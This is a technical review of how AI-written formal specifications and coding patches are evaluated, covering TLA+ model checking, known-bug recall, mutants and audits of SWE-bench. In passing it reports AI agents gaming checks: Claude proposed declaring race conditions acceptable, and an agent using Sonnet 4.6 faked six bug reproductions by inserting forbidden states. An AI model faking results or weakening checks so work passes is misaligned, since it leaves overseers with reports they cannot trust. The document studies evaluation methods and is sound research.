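The credit given for the easy levels, syntax and runtime, explains little of the high scores. According to the SysMoBench project's documentation, these two levels each count for 15 per cent of the overall score, and conformance and invariants for 35 per cent each. Without syntax and runtime, the simpler agents would still average 77 and 78.5 per cent.

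The source of the invariants matters more. SysMoBench tests one model against invariants that people supply, so an agent isn't penalized if it can't think of a useful one, though it has to do so to find a bug. For example, SONiC, an operating system for network switches, has a module that notifies other components when it sets up a backup group. The module failed to notify them when it dismantled the group, so they continued to rely on a group that no longer existed. Specula caught this with an invariant that the module must notify the same components when it dismantles a group as when it sets one up. A textbook on network protocols wouldn't include that rule, because it concerns SONiC's code. About 79 per cent of Specula's invariants similarly concern the code, and the rest come from protocols.

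Textbook invariants can also be wrong for a particular system. In standard Raft, an entry counts as committed only after a majority of servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB has a faster setting that commits an entry once a majority holds it in memory. A model checker using the textbook invariant would report this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant.

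Finding bugs also depends on how the model is searched. The number of states grows so fast with the size of a model that TLC often can't explore them all. A proof would cover every state, but proofs are still hard to produce. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), the best AI agent proved 31 of 70 properties of real systems' specifications. Specula instead derives small models from its main one, each for a single scenario. For one kind of read in etcd, it switches off crashes, allows two reads, and replaces the election procedure with a single step that picks a valid leader. In the database ScyllaDB, it chose a scenario because developers had fixed the related code several times in inconsistent ways, and checking that scenario revealed a new bug. SysMoBench scores only the main model, so a good choice of scenarios doesn't raise the score.

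Conformance is also an average over individual actions, while a bug usually appears only after a sequence of them. Among the 200 bugs that TLC exposed across the 48 systems, the median sequence had nine steps. If a bug requires nine different actions and a model gets each one right with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the chance that all nine are right is 0.75⁹, or about 8 per cent. With a probability of 0.9, it is 39 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and real sequences repeat actions, but they show how a model that gets a quarter of the actions wrong could miss most of the bugs.

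Cheng, Su and colleagues attribute the gap to more invariants, well-chosen scenarios, and models that keep the relevant details. They did not remove these features one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Obvious and subtle properties

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, had already noticed that language models choose poor invariants. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), he examines an AI-written model of a security filter. One action in the model sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block". The invariant requires that whenever `gadgetDetected` is true, `decision` is "block", so it mostly repeats the action. Wayne calls such properties obvious because they fail only for reasons like a missing condition or a forgotten update. Subtle properties fail because of timing or a mistake several steps earlier, and he considers checking them the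 real value of formal methods.

An automatic check for empty invariants would not catch this one. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to write TLA+, gives its top grade only if TLC finds a counterexample after a deliberate change to the invariant. If the change replaces "block" with "allow", TLC finds a counterexample immediately, so the obvious invariant passes the check.

Wayne relates the problem to the difference between strong and weak properties. A property is stronger than another if it implies the other, as the postcondition of contract 2 for max implies that of contract 1. Weak properties help locate errors. In Wayne's example, one strong test implies a thousand weak ones. If the strong test fails and only one weak test does, the weak test shows where to look. But in *Some thoughts on good spec properties*, he recommends properties that describe an actual failure visible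 from outside the system and that cover many narrower properties.

Wayne bases his criticism on one detailed example and his experience with AI-written specifications, and he mentions an exception. Cheng Huang, who had written TLA+ specifications for a decade, used a language model to produce a specification with a much stronger invariant, which requires that a strict read never return a version older than one already committed. Wayne suspects that Huang's expertise made the difference, or that the model benefited from an existing specification in another language.

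Nine months earlier, Wayne had been more enthusiastic. In *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), he reported that Claude 3.7 could fix syntax errors, explain error traces of more than 20 steps, and translate a precisely worded property into TLA+. The two views are compatible because he supplied the ideas in those tasks. When he asked Claude to come up with properties itself, almost all of them were trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to the implementation. When TLC found a race condition, a bug that depends on timing, Claude often suggested declaring race conditions acceptable, the same shortcut as deleting a troublesome clause from a contract.

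Wayne warned in March 2026 that his criticism might be out of date by June. Specula's results suggest that it partly is, at least for a system whose agents must cite evidence for each invariant. His observation about liveness properties still fits. These require that something eventually happens, such as a thread releasing its lock. He and a client could not get Claude to write a good one, and less than 1 per cent of Specula's invariants are of this kind. Specula relies mostly on TLC's built-in search for deadlocks instead.

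### Two checks with opposite blind spots

Specula's agents repair their own models, so they could look for the easiest way to pass, as in other repair loops. A model that allows any change at any time can follow every trace, just as `ensures true` accepts every output, but it fails the invariants. A model in which nothing ever happens satisfies every invariant that holds at the start, but it can't follow the traces. Specula therefore combines trace validation with model checking.

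An example comes from Kudu's version of Raft, in which a leader sends log entries to the other servers. To make a trace pass, an agent changed the model so that a server always replaced the end of its log with the entries in the leader's message. Suppose the server has committed entries a, b and c, and an old message containing only b arrives late. The changed model cuts the log back to a and b, and loses c. The change passed trace validation, but TLC found that it violated the rule that servers must agree on committed entries. In the correct repair, a server removes entries only if they conflict with the message.

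A model could still pass both checks by allowing exactly the recorded traces. It would match every trace, and traces from a working system rarely violate an invariant. But checking it would find no new bugs, because it would contain only behaviour that the engineers had already observed. New traces would reveal this flaw if they included behaviour missing from the recorded ones.

A third check is to reproduce the violations in the real system. Across the 48 systems, 47.5 per cent of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs, while the agents traced 48.8 per cent to errors in the model or the invariants. The models had already passed trace validation before these errors were found.

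This check also depends on the agents not faking results. In the five-system comparison, Specula with Sonnet 4.6 brought 39 false bugs to this stage and correctly rejected 33. It faked reproductions of the other six by inserting illegal states into the running system, which its instructions forbid. With Opus 4.8, the team saw no such violations.

### What convergence means for Specula

Specula's main loop ends when the model follows all the traces and satisfies the protocol's invariants, or when a violation turns out to be a bug. Cheng, Su and colleagues claim that the loop converges if the agents improve from one round to the next. This assumption is stronger than the one behind the 4/δ bound, which requires only a fixed chance of success per attempt. Every recorded run converged. The agents fixed 91.3 per cent of the errors in models and invariants in one round, and no error took more than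 four.

Convergence doesn't show that the invariants are still strong enough, since the agents revised them in 36 of the 48 systems. The slowest case was a SONiC module that manages links with two gateways. The invariant initially required that the two gateways are never both on standby. In each of four rounds, TLC found a legitimate exception, such as a handover after a failure, and the agent revised the invariant to permit it. If one of those exceptions had been a bug, the agent might have permitted that too.

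Specula requires strong evidence before an agent changes an invariant, but an agent also judges the evidence. About 87 per cent of the invariants cite the code or its comments, and a bug in that code could mislead the agent. Cheng, Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee and that such errors can hide bugs. Evaluators need systems with known bugs to measure how often this happens.

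## Recall against known bugs

Specula's count of 62 bugs is hard to interpret without a total to compare it with. Known-bug recall supplies a total by using bugs that people have already found and fixed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect documented bugs, each with the faulty code, the corrected code, and tests that trigger the failure.
2. Have the system write a specification for the affected code without seeing the bug report or the fix.
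3. Check the specification against both versions, and count a detection only if it rejects the faulty version and accepts the corrected one.

Suppose the set contains 20 bugs, and 12 of the 20 specifications reject the faulty version. Four of those 12 also reject the corrected version, so they would reject the code with or without the bug. Recall is therefore 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. A specification must accept the corrected version to count towards recall, but accepting it is not enough without also rejecting the faulty one.

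Evaluators usually check specifications by running the code. They turn a postcondition into an assertion, which stops the program if the condition is false, and then run the tests. When an assertion fails, evaluators can see the input and output that violated it, whereas a failed proof may only mean that the prover is weak. But accepting a specification this way means only that no test violated it.

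"Recall" can also mean the share of reference specifications that a system reproduces. This measure doesn't count bugs, and any gaps in the references are also gaps in the measure.

### Bugs from open-source Java projects

An early version of this method comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* The team, which included Lahiri, had language models turn the comments in a program into postconditions. They first tested these on faulty programs written by a language model, using a score that applies only to postconditions the correct program satisfies:

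> bug-completeness = (faulty programs that violate the postcondition on at least one test input) / (all faulty programs)

The Completeness Rate for Java contracts has the same form, but it relies on a verifier and so counts timeouts as detections.

For each of 164 short Python problems, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 ordinary solutions and 200 with a deliberate error. The team kept the ones that failed the tests in different ways, a median of 55 per problem. They then compared two prompts asking GPT-4 for postconditions. When the prompt asked for the function's full behaviour, 63 per cent of the postconditions were correct, and the correct ones exposed 85 per cent of the faulty programs on average. When it asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77 per cent were correct, so this prompt would rank higher by pass rate, but the correct ones exposed only 52 per cent of the faulty programs.

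The next experiment used real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 835 documented bugs in 17 Java projects, of which 525 were usable. For each method that a fix had changed, the models wrote ten postconditions from the comments and some surrounding code, and another ten with the buggy method added to the prompt. A postcondition counted as detecting a bug if it passed every test on the corrected version and failed at least one on the faulty version.

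One of these bugs was in a library that formats help text for command-line programs. The method's comment defines `width` as the number of characters per line, but an indentation error made some lines too long. Without seeing the method's code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring that no line be longer than `width`. The faulty version violates this postcondition and the corrected version satisfies it.

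GPT-4 detected 35 of the 525 bugs from the comments alone, and 47 when it also saw the buggy code. Adding a second model, StarChat, brought the total to 64 bugs, or 12.2 per cent. That figure is based on 40 attempts per method, so it isn't comparable with recall from a single attempt. In GPT-4's better setting, 39 per cent of individual postconditions compiled and passed all the corrected code's tests.

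Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment exposed a weakness in the procedure that does not depend on the model. Endres and colleagues ran Daikon, the tool that summarises observed runs, on 101 of the bugs. Three of its postconditions counted as detections, but two were wrong. One required a method's result to be close to 1.0 or 1.5. The corrected method can return many other values, but the project's tests never produced them, so the postcondition passed. Evaluators can guard against this by running the corrected code on more inputs than the project's tests supply.

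### Ninety bugs at Google

A more recent experiment compares recall directly with a pass rate. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, had two agents write tests for code at Google, both using the language model Gemini 3 Flash. One wrote tests directly, while the other first wrote a contract in structured English for each function, then based its tests on the contract.

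The team used 90 bugs from Google's issue tracker, in four programming languages. The agents saw the corrected file, but not its existing tests or the bug report, and they weren't told which lines the fix had changed. A bug counted as detected if the new tests passed on the corrected file and at least one failed on the faulty version.

This is easier than the procedure described above because the agents worked from corrected code. The experiment measures whether their tests would catch the bug if it came back, not whether the agents could find it in code that still contains it. The tests detect the bugs, so any part of a contract that the agent didn't turn into a test doesn't count.

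| Measure | Tests written directly | Contract written first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass on corrected code, one run | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Tests pass on corrected code, best of five runs | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Lines of code that the tests execute | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Bug detected, one run | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| Bug detected, within five runs | 53.4% | 63.2% |

The agents' pass rates are nearly identical, and so is the share of lines executed, another common measure of test quality. The agents differ considerably only in how many of the known bugs they detect.

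The last two rows show detect@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k runs detects a bug. Each agent made five runs on each of the 90 bugs, or 450 in all. For k = 1, the estimate is the share of runs that detected their bug, which was 185 of 450 for the agent that wrote contracts. For k = 5, it is the share of bugs that at least one run detected, which was 57 of 90 for the same agent. For values in between, the standard calculation averages over every possible choice of k runs. If two of the five runs detect a bug, the bug contributes 0.4 at k = 1 and 0.7 at k = 2, because seven of the ten possible pairs include at least one of those two runs.

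To estimate the uncertainty, Tufano and colleagues made 10,000 random draws of 90 bugs from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. The 95 per cent intervals for five runs were 43 to 63 per cent for the direct agent and 53 to 73 per cent for the agent with contracts. These intervals overlap, but a bug-by-bug comparison is more sensitive because both agents worked on the same bugs. Both agents detected 45 bugs in common, only the agent with contracts detected another 12, and only the direct agent detected another 3.

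If the agents were equally good, each of those 15 bugs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would have a 3.5 per cent chance of occurring. If one of the 12 bugs had gone to the other agent, the chance would be 12 per cent. The evidence that contracts help is therefore modest, and for three runs or fewer the difference was not statistically significant.

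Running the agents more often on the same bugs would add little information, because for most bugs an agent's five runs either all detected the bug or all missed it. This was true of 59 of the 90 bugs (65.6 per cent) for the direct agent and 52 (57.8 per cent) for the agent with contracts. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of bugs, and halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many.

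A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged whether each contract stated the requirement that the bug had violated. It judged that the contract did so in 275 of the 450 runs. The tests detected the bug in 54.9 per cent of those runs, compared with 19.4 per cent of the others. This may be because a good contract leads to good tests, or because some bugs are easier both to describe and to detect. In 110 runs, the contract stated the requirement but the tests missed the bug, for example because they used only simple inputs. Recall measured through tests therefore understates what the contracts contain, although Gemini had seen the fix and may have accepted vague sentences as stating the requirement.

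### Wrong answers from programming contests

Programming contests are an easier source of documented errors than old versions of real software, which take a lot of work to reconstruct. After a solution passes the official tests on the contest site Codeforces, a rival participant can "hack" it by submitting an input on which it fails. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used these hacks to evaluate specifications for 581 contest problems.

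The agents wrote a precondition and a postcondition in Verus from the problem statement. They had no solution to work from, so a bug in one could not mislead them. As in Spec-Harness, the test cases covered valid and invalid inputs, and right and wrong outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs came mostly from hacks. The team extended Verus to run specifications on concrete values, to avoid depending on proofs alone.

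One of their examples is a search for the first position of 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The correct answer is 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that only requires the element at the returned position to be 20 accepts 1, but it also accepts the wrong answer 3. Testing the postcondition on correct outputs cannot reveal this gap, but testing it on 3 does.

The table shows the share of problems for which each model's specification passed every test:

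| Model | Valid inputs and right outputs only | With invalid inputs and wrong outputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.3-codex lost 19 points and Gemini lost fewer than 5, so the gap between them grew from 6 points to 20. Wrong answers caused only part of these drops because the added cases also include invalid inputs, which test the precondition. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the comparison shows how much a test suite without wrong cases can distort a ranking.

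This score is stricter than known-bug recall, which counts each bug a specification exposes. A specification that rejects 54 of 55 wrong outputs fails the whole problem under this score.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.3-codex had failed because the problems were too hard. They took 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, all with only one correct output per input. It solved 153 of them in Python, so it could often work out what to compute even when its specification was wrong.

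GPT-5.3-codex then judged its own specifications and approved 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong (about 26 per cent), even though a specific test case showed the error in each one. A model that judges another model's work might do better. An AI judge still can't replace testing against the wrong outputs, which takes little compute once someone has collected them.

### False alarms and invented requirements

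Recall needs a companion figure, such as precision, the share of reports that are right, because a system that flags every line of code would find every known bug. SPECA's *Results at a glance* gives both figures for an AI system that generates properties and audits code against them. SPECA examined ten programs that run the Ethereum blockchain network. People had already audited these programs in a public contest, which produced 366 submissions and 15 valid issues.

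SPECA found all 15 issues when experts had added to its properties, but only 8 when it used only automatically generated properties. With so few issues, 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true recall from about 30 to 75 per cent. The 15 out of 15 result is informative only if the experts didn't know the issues when they made their additions.

Three filters raised precision from 56.9 to 66.7 per cent without losing any of the 15 issues. The headline F1 score of 0.80, a standard average of precision and recall, uses the recall that SPECA achieved with expert help. With its automatic recall and the same precision, the F1 score would be 0.59. The largest group of false alarms, 12 of 44, came from how the system interpreted the specification or from deliberate design choices that it reported as bugs.

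The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a model has to guess the requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had language models write small Python functions from short tickets. Another model then wrote tests for the functions. In one condition, the test writer received a full list of rules. In the other, it received only the ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Writing tests, like writing formal specifications, involves deciding which behaviour is right.

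Tests based on the rules never rejected a correct function. Tests based on the ticket rejected 33 per cent of correct functions, and 68 per cent in an experiment where Python's standard library defined the right behaviour. A tester might, for instance, expect a function that formats durations to return "1h 0m 0s" when the right output is "1h".

A tester that combined random inputs with general properties caught 28 of 30 bugs, but it also enforced requirements that were not in the specification. The tester with the list of rules caught all 30. An evaluator who ran only the faulty programs would miss the extra requirements and rate the two testers as nearly equal.

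Some of these false alarms may be reasonable readings of a vague ticket, since Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets leave edge cases open. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) requires reviewers to quote the sentence in the specification that shows a failing test's expectation doesn't follow before they blame the test. If no sentence covers the behaviour, they generally record a gap in the specification instead. Evaluators could apply a similar rule when a generated specification rejects corrected code. The rejection will sometimes be right, because corrected code can still contain another bug.

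### How bugs get into the set

A set of known bugs contains only those that users or earlier methods found. Crashes are probably overrepresented because they are easier to notice than slightly wrong totals. Evaluators narrow the set further. Tufano and colleagues kept only reported bugs that caused a reproducible failure and were fixed in a single source file. Few of the timing bugs that TLA+ is designed to find would qualify. High recall on such a set may mean only that a system finds what existing methods already find.

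The size of this bias depends on how similar the methods are. Endres and colleagues compared their postconditions with TOGA, an older system that generates the expected results of tests. TOGA detected 42 of the same 525 bugs and the postconditions detected 64, but only 5 bugs were detected by both. Most of the bugs TOGA detected involved exceptions (errors a program raises when it cannot continue normally), which the postconditions did not cover.

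The postconditions caught 5 of TOGA's 42 bugs, a recall of 11.9 per cent, which is almost the same as their 12.2 per cent on the full set. A set collected by an unrelated method can therefore give a fair estimate, but a set collected by earlier postcondition tools would probably overstate the recall of new ones. Researchers can address this by drawing bugs from several sources and reporting recall separately for each.

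Two independent methods of finding bugs can also be used to estimate how many bugs exist in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the methods found 64 and 42 bugs, with 5 in common, so the estimate is 64 × 42 / 5, or about 538. The true number is 525. The close match is partly luck, because four shared bugs would have given 672 and six would have given 448. The estimate is also too low if both methods tend to find the same easy bugs. Still, it would give some idea of recall for systems like those Specula examined.

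Recall against a fixed list also leaves out newly discovered bugs. SPECA reported four bugs that the contest's auditors had missed. An evaluator who treats every report outside the list as a false alarm would count such bugs against the system, so people need to review those reports before anyone calculates precision.

### Mutants when real bugs are scarce

New software has no documented bugs, and even old software rarely has many in the same function. A real fix usually comes with only one faulty version, which is too little to show how fully a postcondition constrains a method. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) therefore uses mutants, about 24 for each of 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counts as correct if the original method satisfies it in all the tests, and as complete if it also rejects every mutant.

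On a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions 62.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 48.3 per cent. But GPT-5 wrote complete ones more often, at 25.5 per cent against 20.7, so acceptance and completeness again ranked two systems in opposite orders. Zhang and Zhai also inspected 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had missed a mutant. In 78 per cent of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too weakly, often checking only its type or a broad range.

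The scores depend on how the evaluators make the mutants. Zhang and Zhai made one family by applying fixed rules, such as changing a comparison or deleting a call, and a second by having a language model rewrite a line to introduce a defect. Without the second family, Claude's completeness rises from 20.7 to 29.4 per cent and GPT-5's from 25.5 to 30.9, which shrinks GPT-5's lead from about 5 points to 1.5. Some of the increase is automatic, because there are fewer mutants to reject. But the two families also contain different errors. In most comparisons, between 5 and 25 per cent of the sets that rejected every mutant in one family missed at least one in the other.

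Zhang and Zhai cite earlier research showing that tests that catch mutants also tend to catch real faults. That supports using mutants to rank specifications, but a specification's score on mutants can still differ from its score on real faults. The 2023 experiment on Python problems suggests that deliberate errors are easier to catch than unintended ones. Endres and colleagues calculated bug-completeness twice, once for all the faulty programs and once for only those GPT-3.5 had produced while trying to solve the problem. The second score was lower in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. For GPT-4 it fell from 85 to 81 per cent with the prompt for full behaviour, and from 52 to 40 per cent with the prompt for one aspect.

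The difference was larger for weak postconditions. Those that checked the type of the result caught 27 per cent of all the faulty programs but only 14 per cent of the unintentionally faulty ones. Type checks were also the most common kind, appearing in 47 per cent of the postconditions that the team classified. Including deliberate errors can therefore make a common, weak check look about twice as effective.

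Even the unintentional errors are a language model's mistakes on short exercises, and bugs in large projects may be harder still to detect. Evaluators who have some real bugs can measure recall on both those bugs and the mutants to see how far the mutant score overestimates recall on real bugs. They can then use the mutants to compare specifications in detail.

### Fixes that the model may have seen

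Language models may also have trained on public bug collections. Defects4J was in StarChat's training data and may have been in GPT-4's. Endres and colleagues point out that Defects4J contained no postconditions for its methods, and they know of no public dataset that did. But a model that has memorized a corrected method could use it to write a postcondition that the faulty version violates.

Tufano and colleagues have a better defence for their comparison. Both agents used the same model, so they argue that memory of the bugs cannot explain the difference between the two. This is plausible, although writing a contract first could help a model recall details it would otherwise not use. The argument also doesn't apply to the absolute figures. If Gemini had seen some of the fixes, 63.2 per cent would overstate what the agent can do on unfamiliar bugs.

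Evaluators can avoid memorisation by using bugs that people reported and fixed after the model's training data ends. They can also compare recall on bugs from before and after that date, since a sharp drop would suggest memorisation. But there are few recent bugs, so recall estimates are imprecise, and the bugs stop being new once a later model trains on them. Automation reduces the work of replacing them. The pipeline behind *Verus-SpecGym* can turn new contest problems into tasks, and Zhang and Zhai estimate that refreshing their mutant benchmark would take experts less than 50 hours a year.

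A specification can also draw on information about a bug from material around the code. Specula's agents read past bug reports to find invariants, which is sensible when the aim is to find new bugs but could inflate recall if it were measured on those same reports. For example, if the system turned a report that a server lost committed data into an invariant that servers never lose committed data, the specification would detect the bug because it restates the report. Corrected code can also reveal the bug, for example in a comment that explains a newly added check.

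To prevent this, evaluators can restore the code, documentation and issue tracker to their state on the day before someone reported the bug. If the system has to see the corrected code, they can at least remove comments that the fix added. The detection of the bug in the help-text library was fair because the comment above the faulty method already contained the rule about line width, and GPT-4 only had to state it precisely.

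### Recall as a target

Known-bug recall could also degrade if people optimise for it. For the function max from the beginning, a contract could require only that the result for 2 and 5 is 5 and the result for 4 and 4 is 4. The correct program satisfies this contract and all four buggy programs violate it, so its recall is 100 per cent. Yet it permits any result for every other pair of inputs. A contract that specifies almost nothing can therefore get perfect recall, just as `ensures true` can get a perfect pass rate.

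A repair loop that receives the list of missed bugs could produce such contracts by adding one narrow clause for each bug. Training on a fixed set of bugs could have the same effect. If evaluators hold some bugs back for the final score, they should split the set by project or by date, because two bugs in the same function may violate the same requirement.

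## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and being fit to merge

Coding benchmarks reverse the roles of program and specification. The AI system writes the program, and a fixed set of tests serves as the specification by determining whether the program is correct. The score is too high if weak tests pass incorrect programs, and too low if overly strict tests fail correct ones.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

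The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. One group fails on the old code and passes after the original fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the patch breaks nothing else. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test.

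The tests come from the same change as the original fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that programmers wrote most of them to confirm that this one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used to report progress.

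### Would the project accept the patch?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether a patch that passes the hidden tests would also satisfy the people who run the project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers had to decide whether to merge each patch into the project's main code or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

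Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so they would reject some patches whoever wrote them. To measure how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of them, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 per cent of the tasks, the model scores 50 per cent (34 / 0.68). The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

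METR reports that the average gap between the test score and the merge rate is 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the patch passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks on which maintainers would merge the patch | 23% | 34% |
| Gap | 35 points | 24 points |

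METR summarises its finding as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass. These averages put the rejection rate at 60 per cent before the adjustment and about 40 per cent after it.

The size of the gap depends on the 68 per cent acceptance rate for human patches, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between 54 and 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their own project had merged, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the gap look larger than it is.

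### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

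Fussiness about details doesn't explain the whole gap. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put about 85 per cent of the human patches at 80 per cent or higher. When METR counted every patch at or above that level as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

There is weaker evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

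METR does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The review differed from normal practice too. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a self-reported score of 95.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5. Nobody has repeated the study with models of that strength.

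METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests, and used the 31 failed patches to check this. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers accepted a failed patch for only one of them. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. The check also can't detect a patch that works but is badly written, because the maintainers would reject it for the bad writing.

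### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a specific implementation that the issue did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the issue had not asked for, and a further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

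In one task, the agent must change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the programmer created for the original fix. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, but the agent is told about only one.

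The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Tests that reject correct work can cause such failures, so over-strict tests are more common in these problems than in the rest of the benchmark. Weak tests are less common, because they make a problem easier to pass. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. That is above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated.

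Aggarwal and Hu have since estimated the rate for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the text of each issue and its tests, and counted a problem as over-strict only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On problems that people had already labelled, this method flagged 89 per cent of the over-strict ones and 4 per cent of the fair ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 23 per cent. However, the labelled problems were mostly clear cases, and the two models agreed less often on the full benchmark, so the error rates there may be higher.

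Their results also show that such a figure depends strongly on which problems are selected. The method flagged 85 per cent of the problems that none of the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved, but only 5 per cent of those that at least 90 per cent of these agents solved.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged problems. One flagged issue is a request to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The original test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify what it should return. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61 per cent passed the loosened ones. Counting these patches as correct would raise the scores of the 30 agents by up to 12 points. But some of them may have passed only because the new tests were too lenient. When Claude loosened the tests of problems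 that neither model had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed.

### Models that have seen the answers

A model that scores 95 per cent fails only 25 problems, so if at least 82 problems have tests that reject correct work, it must have passed at least 57 of them. A model may sometimes guess the unstated requirement from the surrounding code. It may also remember it from training, because the projects in SWE-bench, like those in Defects4J, are public.

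OpenAI found evidence of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task need a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which is correct. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

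Correcting faulty tests doesn't solve the problem of training exposure. A patch that a model reproduces from its training data may work perfectly and deserve to pass, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem it hasn't seen. Exposure can also hide over-strict tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the tests require but the issue left out.

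### Auditing and repairing SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Each task adds a list of requirements to the problem description. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

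This time an automatic filter screened all 731 tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI summarises the two figures as about 30 per cent. Because the filter covered every task, this is an estimate for the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4 per cent from February, though it could be too low if the filter missed some broken tasks. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35 per cent of the same tasks for over-strict tests alone.

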